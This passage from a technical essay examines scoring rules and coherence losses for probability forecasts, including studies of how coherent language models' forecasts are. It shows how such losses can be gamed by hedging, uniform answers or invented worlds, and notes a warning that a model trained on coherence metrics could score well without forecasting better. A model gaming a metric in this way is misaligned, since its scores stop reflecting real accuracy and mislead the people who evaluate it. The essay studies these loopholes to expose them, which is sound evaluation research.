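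The test can also expose flaws in scores that do use the outcome. Suppose a scorer pays a dollar minus the Brier loss, plus a ten-cent bonus if the report is a multiple of 0.1. A report of 0.79 earns about 96 cents if it rains and 38 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.8 earns $1.06 or 46 cents. Since 0.8 pays more either way, nobody should report 0.79, even if they believe it. But passing the test does not prove that a rule is strictly proper. A loss equal to the distance between the report and the outcome passes, yet it gives forecasters an incentive to report 0 or 1.

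### Putting the report in place of the outcome

A scorer who lacks the outcome might try to estimate the loss from the report. The expected Brier loss is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), but the scorer doesn't know p. If the scorer assumes that the forecaster is honest, the scorer can substitute r for p, which leaves r(1 − r). This is the loss the forecaster would expect if she believed her report.

| Report r | r(1 − r) | Expected Brier loss at belief 0.9 | Expected Brier loss at belief 0.5 |
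|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The estimate r(1 − r) is exactly right for an honest forecaster. It is 0.09 for the forecaster who believes 0.9 and 0.25 for her colleague, who thinks rain is as likely as not. But if the scorer grades people on r(1 − r), both can reduce their loss to zero by reporting 0 or 1, whatever they believe.

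Using another strictly proper rule does not solve the problem. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a score of G(p), so a scorer who takes the report r at face value awards G(r). Because G is strictly convex, its highest value is always at an extreme, where the forecaster claims to be certain of some outcome. Under the Brier loss, certain rain and certain dry weather tie for the highest score. If the rule also adds one point whenever it rains, it remains strictly proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. But G(r) becomes r², so every forecaster gets the highest score by reporting that rain is certain.

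A scorer who rewards uncertainty to avoid encouraging false certainty encourages hedging instead. Statisticians measure the uncertainty in a distribution by its *entropy*. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, use the word for the lowest expected loss that someone with a given belief can achieve. For the Brier loss on a yes-or-no question, someone who believes the probability of "yes" is p has an entropy of p(1 − p). If the scorer gives a reward of r(1 − r) for a report of r, the reward is highest at 0.5. With n possible outcomes, the best report gives each a probability of 1/n. A forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.9 would therefore have to report 0.5 to get the highest reward.

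Combining the estimate with the real loss doesn't work either. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that some statisticians use to choose between models, which adds the variance of a model's own prediction to its squared error. For a rain forecast that variance is r(1 − r), and the total is

(r − outcome)² + r(1 − r)

This penalty equals the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − r if it rains and r if it stays dry. The forecaster who believes 0.9 should therefore report 1. Gneiting and Raftery show that for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, she should state her average estimate as if she were certain of it. Confidence terms in training losses can have the same effect.

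### When the outcome is known but honesty still fails

Strict properness guarantees honest reports only if the forecaster maximizes her expected score. Suppose the scorer pays a dollar minus the Brier loss, and the forecaster is risk-averse and values every doubling of her payment equally. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.9, her best report is about 0.78. This report earns her less on average than 0.9 would, but she loses less if it stays dry.

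Scorers can remove this motive with a lottery. In the experiments of *Metacognition about the past and future*, subjects stated the probability that they had answered a question correctly. A computer then drew a number from 1 to 100. If the stated percentage was above that number, the subject won a point for a correct answer and lost a point for a wrong one. If it was below, the subject entered a lottery, winning a point with a percentage chance equal to the number drawn and losing one otherwise.

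Every subject won or lost exactly one point, so even risk-averse subjects had no reason to hedge. If a subject believes the event has probability p and reports r, the expected reward is 2pr − r². This equals p² − (r − p)², which is highest when r = p.

The guarantee also requires that the report not influence the outcome. Grünwald and Dawid state this as the assumption that Nature takes no account of the decision-maker's choice. That is reasonable for rain, but a well-known analyst who forecasts a bank's failure might frighten its depositors. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.3 plus half the probability she announces. Only an announcement of 0.6 matches the resulting chance, and its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If she announces that failure is certain, the chance rises to 0.8 and her expected loss falls to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

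Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar problem when an expert both recommends a plan and predicts its results. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely results, while another plan is certain to turn out badly. An expert paid according to the Brier score would recommend the bad plan, because he can predict its result perfectly.

A forecaster might also judge each report r by the worst loss it could bring. Under the Brier loss, that is the larger of r² and (1 − r)². A report of 0.9 could lose 0.81, whereas a report of 0.5 always loses 0.25, the lowest possible maximum. A forecaster who minimizes her worst-case loss therefore reports 0.5 whatever she believes, even if she knows that the scorer will check the weather. Her worst-case loss depends only on r, so she has turned the Brier loss into a reports-only score.

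A cautious forecaster who trusts some of her information need not report 0.5. Suppose she is sure that the chance of rain is between 0.7 and 0.95, and she wants to minimize her worst-case expected loss. She should report 0.7, which limits her expected loss to 0.21, whereas a report of 0.9 could have an expected loss of 0.25. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, under broad conditions, a forecaster who is cautious in this way reports the highest-entropy distribution among those she considers possible. They take no position on whether people should reason this way.

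Some philosophers defend such caution for someone who has no evidence yet. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, summarizes his earlier argument that a set of probabilities is irrational if another set has a lower worst-case inaccuracy. Under the conditions he places on measures of inaccuracy, this rules out every distribution except the uniform one. *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) objects that probabilities chosen this way prevent learning from experience. For example, someone who gives equal probability to every possible sequence of ten coin tosses, and then sees nine heads in a row, must still give the tenth toss a 0.5 chance of heads, even if the coin might be biased.

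## Coherence losses and the reports they cannot tell apart

A *coherence loss* is a number that is zero when a forecaster's reports are consistent with each other and positive when they conflict. The forecaster who believes 0.9 and her colleague who believes 0.5 can both get a loss of zero by reporting honestly, but they can also get it by reporting any of many lists of numbers that neither believes.

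### Atoms and events

Suppose the scorer asks for the probability of rain on Tuesday, on Wednesday, on both days, and on at least one of them. Each possible combination of these four events happening or not happening is an *atom*. The columns of this table show the four atoms. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 otherwise.

| Event | Both days wet | Only Tuesday wet | Only Wednesday wet | Both days dry |
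|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain on Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain on both days | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain on at least one day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We call this grid of zeros and ones M. Each column lists the outcomes of the four questions if the corresponding atom is the real one.

A list of reports r is *coherent* if r = Mπ for some probability distribution π over the atoms. Each event's report is then the sum of the probabilities of the atoms that have a 1 in that event's row of M. For example, if the four atoms have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the four reports are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Every coherent list is a weighted average of the columns of M, with the atoms' probabilities as weights.

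Events are *logically independent* if every combination of them happening or not happening is possible. With n such events there are 2ⁿ atoms, as *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) notes. Rain on Tuesday and rain on Wednesday give four atoms, and the other two questions add none because their answers follow from the first two. Rain in each of fifty cities gives 2⁵⁰ atoms, more than a quadrillion.

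### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose the forecaster reports 0.6 for Tuesday, 0.5 for Wednesday, 0.4 for both days and 0.9 for at least one. Suppose also that she will buy or sell tickets at these prices, where each ticket pays a dollar if its event happens. A bettor buys the Tuesday and Wednesday tickets from her for $1.10 and sells her the other two for $1.30. Each pair of tickets pays one dollar for every wet day, so the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 20 cents whatever the weather.

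A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it into the theorem that a list of reports is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it.

One half of the proof starts from r = Mπ. Every ticket's price then equals its average payout under π, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero and therefore cannot make a profit in every atom.

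For the other half, *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) uses Gordan's theorem, a result about tables of numbers. Make a table whose entry for event i and atom j is Mᵢⱼ − rᵢ, the profit from buying one ticket on that event if that atom occurs. Gordan's theorem implies that exactly one of two things is true:

- Some choice of stakes on the events, positive or negative, gives a profit in every atom.
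- Some weights on the atoms, none negative and not all zero, make the average profit on every ticket zero.

The first case is a Dutch book. In the second, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a distribution π with Mπ = r, so the reports are coherent.

The theorem does not show that an incoherent forecaster will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia article points out that she can refuse to bet, and that reversing every bet in a Dutch book would guarantee her a profit. A scorer uses the bets only to measure how badly the reports conflict.

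### Measuring incoherence

Doubling every stake doubles the profit, so a measure based on profit needs a limit on the stakes. The penalty that Andrews proposed is the largest guaranteed profit on a total stake of at most one dollar:

L(r) = maximum over stakes b of [ minimum over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − rᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

A negative stake means selling a ticket instead of buying one. Choosing the best stakes is a *linear program*, an optimization problem with only straight-line functions, which computers can solve efficiently if the table is not too large. In the rain example, the bettor staked four dollars and made 20 cents, or five cents per dollar.

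Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that the same number is also a distance:

L(r) = minimum over distributions π of [ maximum over events i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − rᵢ| ]

To find it, we look for the coherent list closest to r, where the distance between two lists is the largest difference in any single report. In the rain example, raising the first two reports by 0.05 and lowering the other two by 0.05 gives 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.85. This list is coherent because atoms with probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 produce it. No coherent list is closer, because the bettor can guarantee five cents per dollar, and the most the bettor can guarantee per dollar equals the distance from r to the closest coherent list.

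Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be negative but no more than one standard deviation below zero, and 0.3833 that it would be between zero and one standard deviation above. It gave 0.8167 for a return in either range, although the first two probabilities add up to 0.7833. The bettor can guarantee a profit of a third of the difference, about 1.1 cents per dollar, by spreading the stake over the three events.

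Writing L(r) as a distance shows that it is zero for every coherent list and positive for every other. Andrews argues in the measure's favor that if a model's answers have zero loss, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate the probability axioms. But this also leaves a scorer with nothing left to test when trying to tell one coherent forecaster from another.

### Three forecasters with a loss of zero

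Suppose the scorer gives three people the earlier questionnaire about rain in fifty cities and in every pair of them. The first person has studied the weather in all fifty cities, has coherent beliefs and reports them honestly.

The second knows nothing about the weather and gives every atom the same probability. Under this *uniform assignment*, the reports are 0.5 for each city and 0.25 for each pair. The third reports with complete confidence that every city will be dry, so all 1,275 of his answers are 0. All three have a coherence loss of zero. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and call such dogmatism "perfectly coherent".

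A coherence loss gives someone with coherent beliefs the same score for any other coherent list of probabilities as for her own. She has a reason to avoid contradicting herself, but the uniform assignment and the invented drought are also free of contradictions.

Someone whose beliefs are incoherent does worse by reporting them than by reporting coherent probabilities she doesn't believe. Suppose a forecaster, having thought about the two questions separately, believes the probability of rain is 0.9 and the probability of no rain is 0.3. Her honest reports have a loss of 0.1 under Andrews's measure. Reporting 0.5 for both has a loss of zero, although it hides her opinion that rain is likely.

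### Answering 0.5 to everything

The uniform assignment differs from answering 0.5 to every question. Both give 0.5 for "rain on Tuesday" and "no rain on Tuesday", but the uniform assignment gives 0.25 for "rain on both days". The difference matters because some coherence losses check only selected relationships between reports, and a constant answer of 0.5 passes many of these checks.

Paleka and colleagues use the ten checks below. P, Q and R stand for events, and r(Q if P) is the reported probability of Q assuming P happens. The last column gives the uniform assignment when P, Q and R are logically independent. The consequence check needs one event to imply another, so its example uses rain on both days, which implies rain on Tuesday.

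| Check | Requirement | Constant 0.5 | Uniform assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | r(P) + r(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | r(P) = r(P in other words) | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | r(P) ≤ r(Q) if P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| And-or | r(P) + r(Q) = r(P or Q) + r(P and Q) | 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
| And | max(r(P) + r(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ r(P and Q) ≤ min(r(P), r(Q)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
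| Or | max(r(P), r(Q)) ≤ r(P or Q) ≤ min(1, r(P) + r(Q)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| But | r(P or Q) = r(P) + r(Q but not P) | **Fails:** 0.5 ≠ 1 | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| Conditional | r(P) × r(Q if P) = r(P and Q) | **Fails:** 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Double conditional | r(P) × r(Q if P) × r(R if P and Q) = r(P and Q and R) | **Fails:** 0.125 ≠ 0.5 | 0.125 = 0.125 |
| Expected evidence | r(P) = r(P if Q) × r(Q) + r(P if not Q) × (1 − r(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 |

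The constant answer passes seven of the ten checks, while the uniform assignment passes all ten. Paleka and colleagues give constant 0.5, which passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, as an example of how a bad forecaster could do well on a single check.

A constant answer of 0.5 passes the "and", "or" and "and-or" checks because 0.5 can be a coherent answer to every question they use. Someone who expected Tuesday and Wednesday to have the same weather, with wet and dry equally likely, could honestly report 0.5 for rain on Tuesday, on Wednesday, on both days and on at least one. That person would have to report 0 for "rain on Wednesday but not Tuesday", so an answer of 0.5 to that question fails the "but" check.

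A constant answer of 0.5 is also incoherent when a question has three possible results. If a football team can win, draw or lose, reporting 0.5 for each gives a total of 1.5. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check in a loss used to train a language model. The penalty is based on the squared difference between the total and 1, which here is 0.25. A uniform report of one third for each result has no penalty. The training loss also includes the Brier loss on resolved questions, so it doesn't rely on coherence alone.

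The uniform assignment also depends on the list of atoms, as the football example shows. If the scorer asks only whether the team will win, there are two atoms and the uniform report for a win is 0.5. If the scorer also asks about a draw, there are three atoms and that report falls to one third. Someone who made a new list for each batch of questions could contradict herself, so she needs to fix one list at the start. The problem does not arise when the questions are logically independent, because each new question splits every atom in two and leaves the earlier reports unchanged.

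### Adding more checks

Paleka and colleagues reply to the constant answer that they think a forecaster would struggle to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. A forecaster does need something better than one repeated number to pass all ten checks.

More checks can also find conflicts that a few would miss. In *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019), a doctor thinks that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. In the data, each gene is present in 60% of patients. If the doctor is right, the probability that a patient has at least one gene from any given pair is 1. All three pairs pass the "or" check, since 1 lies between 0.6 and 1. But the six probabilities are incoherent, because patients who all have at least two genes must average at least two, while the data give an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A bettor who buys the three gene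 tickets for 60 cents each and sells the three pair tickets for a dollar each will make at least 20 cents, whatever genes the patient has.

Adding checks can rule out more incoherent lists, but never a coherent one, because every valid check follows from the probability axioms. Andrews and Sarkar note that their loss can rise but never fall as the scorer adds events. For the uniform assignment, it is always zero. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary choose the checks that a model is most likely to fail, but a coherent forecaster would pass every valid check.

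The reply also concerns only whether someone has a consistent model of the world, and a consistent model can be wrong. The forecaster who says that every city will be dry has a consistent model. Paleka and colleagues require each check to hold for every possible set of outcomes, so a person who invents one possible world and answers every question from it will pass them all. Working out the uniform assignment takes only logic and no knowledge of the weather, since it depends on which combinations of events are possible and not on how likely they are.

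### When logic is hard

The logic can be hard to work out, so the uniform assignment may be impractical to compute. Finger describes the problem of deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Andrews's linear program is fast relative to the number of atoms, but that number doubles with each new logically independent event.

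To make the uniform assignment, a forecaster has to know what share of the atoms each event includes. For rain in both of two cities, the share is easy to see: a quarter. But if an event requires dozens of other events to satisfy a long list of conditions, she may have to check an enormous number of combinations.

The difficulty can arise even with a single question. The Stanford Encyclopedia article discusses someone who has no idea whether a statement is true, though it is a truth of logic. A report of 0.5 seems reasonable given her evidence, but the only coherent report is 1. An honest forecaster can therefore have a positive coherence loss because she has not solved a logic problem.

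Inventing a single world may be much easier. A forecaster who decides that Tuesday will be wet and Wednesday dry can answer "rain on both days" with 0 and "rain on at least one day" with 1 without counting any atoms. If the events constrain one another, finding a possible combination can be hard, but she only needs one. For next week's weather, she could copy last week's, which is known to be possible because it happened.

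She could also sound less certain by inventing ten possible worlds and reporting, for each event, the share of them in which it happens. If it rains in London in seven of the ten, she reports 0.7. For a conditional question, she counts only the worlds in which the condition holds. If there are none, any answer passes the conditional checks. Her reports are always coherent, and they look more like considered judgments than a list of zeros and ones would.

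Finger cites a result that any coherent list of k reports can come from a distribution that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 worlds. The 1,275 reports about fifty cities can therefore come from a distribution over at most 1,276 of the quadrillion or more possible worlds.

### Losses that reward hedging

Some coherence losses also give a forecaster who makes random errors a reason to hedge. One is the *arbitrage metric* that Paleka and colleagues use to measure how badly a forecaster fails a check.

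Like Andrews's loss, it is a profit that a bettor can guarantee, but the stakes are limited differently. The forecaster's reports are the opening prices in a market where prices move as the bettor trades. Moving an event's price from r to r′ earns the bettor log r′ − log r if the event happens and log(1 − r′) − log(1 − r) if it does not. For example, if the forecaster reports 0.7 for an event and 0.4 for the same event worded differently, the bettor does best to move both prices to about 0.555, which guarantees a profit of 0.095. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 clearly fails the conditional check, where the bettor's profit is about 0.069.

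If a forecaster reports a for "rain" and b for "no rain", the metric is

−2 × log( √(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b) )

The second report implies that the probability of rain is 1 − b, so the metric compares two probabilities of rain, a and 1 − b. Let e be the difference between them and x the point halfway between them. When e is small, the sum of the two square roots is about 1 − e² / (8x(1 − x)), so the metric is about

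e² / (4x(1 − x))

The denominator is largest at x = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as x approaches 0 or 1. A contradiction of the same size therefore costs more when the forecaster is more confident:

| Reports for "rain" and "no rain" | Implied probabilities of rain | Arbitrage metric | Squared violation, (a + b − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
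| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.89 and 0.99 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

Paleka and colleagues chose this behavior deliberately. They object that earlier measures treated the first and third pairs as equally inconsistent, which they find counterintuitive in many applications. For many purposes, the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of rain does matter more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

But it has a side effect for a forecaster who can't control her reports exactly. Suppose each report comes out 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Half the time the errors cancel and the reports add up to 1, and the other half the total is off by 0.1. If she aims for an honest 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, the metric averages about 0.015. If she aims for 0.5 and 0.5, it averages about 0.005 whatever she believes, so hedging cuts her expected loss by two-thirds.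 This follows from the formula Paleka and colleagues published, but it is not one of their findings.

The incentive to hedge also depends on the errors being the same size at every probability. Paleka and colleagues describe another noisy forecaster, who simulates the world n times and reports how often each event happened. Her errors are smaller near 0 and 1, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. That factor of p(1 − p) cancels the one in the metric, so her expected loss is about 1/(2n) whatever her belief, and she gains almost nothing by hedging. Whether the metric rewards a particular language model for hedging depends on how the model's errors vary with its confidence.

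A squared-violation loss does not have this side effect on a negation pair. With errors of 0.05 in either direction, the loss averages 0.005 whether the forecaster aims for 0.9 or 0.5. Yuan and colleagues use squared violations for negation pairs and for questions with three or more possible results.

When one event implies another, Yuan and colleagues use a penalty that applies only if the reports are in the wrong order. In one of their examples, the events are a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.62 for the first and 0.60 for the second, and makes the same random errors of 0.05. A quarter of the time, her reports are 0.57 and 0.65, which are in the wrong order by 0.08, so the average violation is 0.02. If she aims for 0.70 and 0.55 instead, her reports are never in the wrong order. The penalty therefore gives a noisy forecaster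 a reason to exaggerate the difference between her two probabilities.

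## What coherence does and does not say about accuracy

A forecaster who reports 0.6 for "rain" and 0.6 for "no rain" can improve her score without knowing anything about the weather. Her total Brier loss on the two questions is 0.52, and changing both reports to 0.5 lowers it to 0.50, whether or not it rains. Coherence is therefore connected with accuracy, even though a coherence loss cannot distinguish honest reports from invented ones.

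### Accuracy dominance

One list of reports *dominates* another if its total loss is lower whatever happens. Every incoherent list has a coherent list that dominates it. De Finetti proved this for the Brier loss in 1974. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998, online 2022), the philosopher Joyce used accuracy to argue that rational beliefs must obey the probability axioms. He considered the Dutch book argument too practical because it concerns losing money rather than being wrong.

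In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the result for every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the losses from separate questions. Others extended it to non-additive rules. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) replaced continuity with a weaker condition.

For the Brier loss, the proof is geometric. A list of n reports is a point in n-dimensional space, and so is each atom's column of zeros and ones in the table M. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the list's point to the point for the atom that occurs. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of the atoms' points, so they form a convex region.

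Let r be an incoherent list, and let g be the closest point to it in this region, called the *projection* of r. For any atom's point v, the angle at g between the lines to r and v is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from g toward v would stay inside the region and come closer to r. It follows that

(distance from r to v)² ≥ (distance from r to g)² + (distance from g to v)²

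Replacing r with g therefore lowers the total loss in every atom by at least the squared distance between r and g. In the rain example, each report moves by 0.1, so the total loss falls by at least 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) states the same guarantee for other strictly proper rules. It replaces squared distance with the extra loss that someone who believed g would expect from reporting r instead of g. The projection depends on the rule. For the earlier reports of 0.7 and 0.4 for the same event in different words, the Brier projection moves both to 0.55. The logarithmic projection moves both to about 0.555, as the bettor did under Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric.

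Projecting a long list can be impractical because there are so many atoms. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a method that needs less computation because it repairs a few related reports at a time. Each step lowers the total Brier loss whatever the outcomes, even if the whole list never becomes coherent.

### Choosing among coherent reports

The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5, and so is 0.1 and 0.9:

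| Reports for "rain" and "no rain" | Total loss if it rains | Total loss if it stays dry | Expected total loss at belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1.46 |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.9 but reports 0.6 for both the event and its complement. She expects to lower her penalty by 0.02 if she moves to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, and by another 0.32 if she then reports what she believes. But the scorer cannot calculate from the reports alone whether she should move to 0.9 and 0.1 or to 0.1 and 0.9.

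Under a strictly proper rule, no coherent list of probabilities dominates another. Any coherent list could be someone's honest report, and as shown earlier, if two honest reports differ, each scores better than the other under some outcome.

An incoherent list can also be far more accurate than a coherent one. Reporting 0.9 for "rain" and 0.2 for "no rain" gives a total loss of 0.05 if it rains, a tenth of the loss from reporting 0.5 for both. Dominance implies only that some coherent pair has a slightly lower loss than 0.9 and 0.2 whether or not it rains. One such pair is 0.85 and 0.15, which has a loss of 0.045 if it rains.

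Several coherent lists can dominate the same incoherent one. In an example from Predd and colleagues, one event implies another, as rain on both days implies rain on Tuesday. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.95 for rain on both days and 0.55 for rain on Tuesday. The projection is 0.75 for each, but reports of 0.6 and 0.9 also dominate the original pair. If only Tuesday is wet, the reports of 0.6 and 0.9 have a total loss of 0.37, compared with 0.625 for the projection. In every other case, the projection's loss is lower by 0.045. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgment about how likely it is that only Tuesday will be wet.

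### Repairs that spoil a good answer

Dominance concerns the total loss, so a repair can make an individual answer worse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability cannot coherently exceed the first, so the projection moves both to 0.45, which makes the first answer worse if the candidate loses.

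If the true probabilities are 0.50 for the 1% margin and 0.40 for the 5% margin, the projection improves both reports. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the report for the 1% margin was exactly right, and the projection makes it less accurate. The expected extra loss on that question rises from zero to 0.0025, while on the 5% question it falls from 0.04 to 0.0225. The total still falls by 0.015, but someone who cared only about the 1% question would have done better to leave the reports alone.

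A scorer could make the more reliable report move less by giving it more weight. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets (2020)* allows such weights in its measures of inaccuracy, to reflect that some questions matter more than others. If the 1% question counts nine times as much as the 5% question, the projection moves both reports to 0.41. If the weights are reversed, it moves them to 0.49. With either choice, the projection lowers the weighted total in every outcome, and the scorer cannot tell from 0.40 and 0.50 alone which report deserves the larger weight.

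### Coherence and accuracy across language models

Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if the forecasters who contradict themselves least also tend to know most. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models, some of which they also prompted to reason before answering. They used 242 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 resolved questions generated from news articles. They built groups of logically related questions from these, asked the models each question separately, and compared each forecaster's average arbitrage metric with its average Brier loss. A positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

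| Check | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the three highest correlations are for the three checks that a constant answer of 0.5 fails. Perhaps a weak forecaster can pass the other checks by answering near 0.5, but the sample is too small to be confident. At most 14 forecasters remained after Paleka and colleagues excluded those with a Brier loss above 0.25, which they did to avoid favoring their own hypothesis. The correlations also depend on the metric. With a second metric, based on the sampling error of a forecaster who simulates the world many times, the correlation for the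 expected evidence check on the forecasting-site questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation comes from general ability, because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the Brier loss with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found a correlation of 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined coherence checks correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier loss than this test, which has nothing to do with forecasting.

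Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in a narrower setting. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and each model gave each event's probability in a separate session. Across 100 combinations of stock and date, a bettor's average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Average Brier losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier loss had a correlation of 0.91.

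A forecaster who always used the uniform assignment, giving each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25, would be an exception to this pattern. Her coherence loss would be zero, lower than that of any of the 15 models. But her average Brier loss over the 14 events would be 0.214 wherever the return fell, which is close to the worst model's. None of the models answered this way, so the correlation among them is not evidence about forecasters who do.

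Dominance explains little of the difference between the more coherent models. If a model's reports are all within 0.01 of some coherent list, the reduction in Brier loss that projection guarantees is at most 0.01² = 0.0001 per question, while the models' losses differ by up to 0.019. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed reduction is at least 0.003 per question, a larger share. Most of the correlation must have another source, such as some models being better at using the return history. Some models may also have learned the outcomes in training, because their knowledge extended past the test dates. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this could affect the accuracy figures. It could also strengthen the correlation, since a model that remembered every outcome would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent.

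A model's coherence can depend heavily on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared, although the change gave it no more information about the stock. When they added a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, its incoherence rose. Anyone comparing two models' coherence therefore needs to question them in the same way.

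Training a model to be accurate can also make it more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future (2025)* describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 54,000 forecasting questions with known answers, with no reward for coherence. On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, the arbitrage metric fell by 15% overall. It fell by 75% on the "and" check but rose by 46% on the negation check. This result from one model suggests that better forecasting brings some coherence, though not on every check.

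Nobody had trained the models in these comparisons to lower the coherence loss being measured. The link between coherence and accuracy could break down if a developer rewarded coherence directly, as with the gaps between estimates that Potash measured. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their metrics could learn to score well on them without forecasting any better.

### Making one model's forecasts coherent

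Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more coherent. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model a question and a logically related one, such as its negation. It then adjusts both answers to the coherent prices that a bettor would choose under the arbitrage metric, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question.

One adjustment may not be enough. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Adjusting each answer against the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the process up to four times. With GPT-4o mini on the news questions, four rounds gave these results:

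| Check imposed | Arbitrage metric on that check, before and after | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.173 |

Imposing the negation check removed almost 90% of the contradictions between forecasts for questions and their negations, but the forecasts became less accurate. They also did worse on other checks, with the metric for the conditional check rising from 0.062 to 0.131. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy.

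These results do not contradict the dominance theorem, because the Brier loss in the table covers only the original questions. If the model answers negated questions less accurately, each adjustment mixes a better answer with a worse one. The improvements from paraphrases and expected evidence are hard to attribute to coherence, because both methods also combine several answers from the same model, and averaging reduces random error. The experiment also covered only a few combinations of checks on one inexpensive model, because four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question.

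### Separating coherence from other improvements

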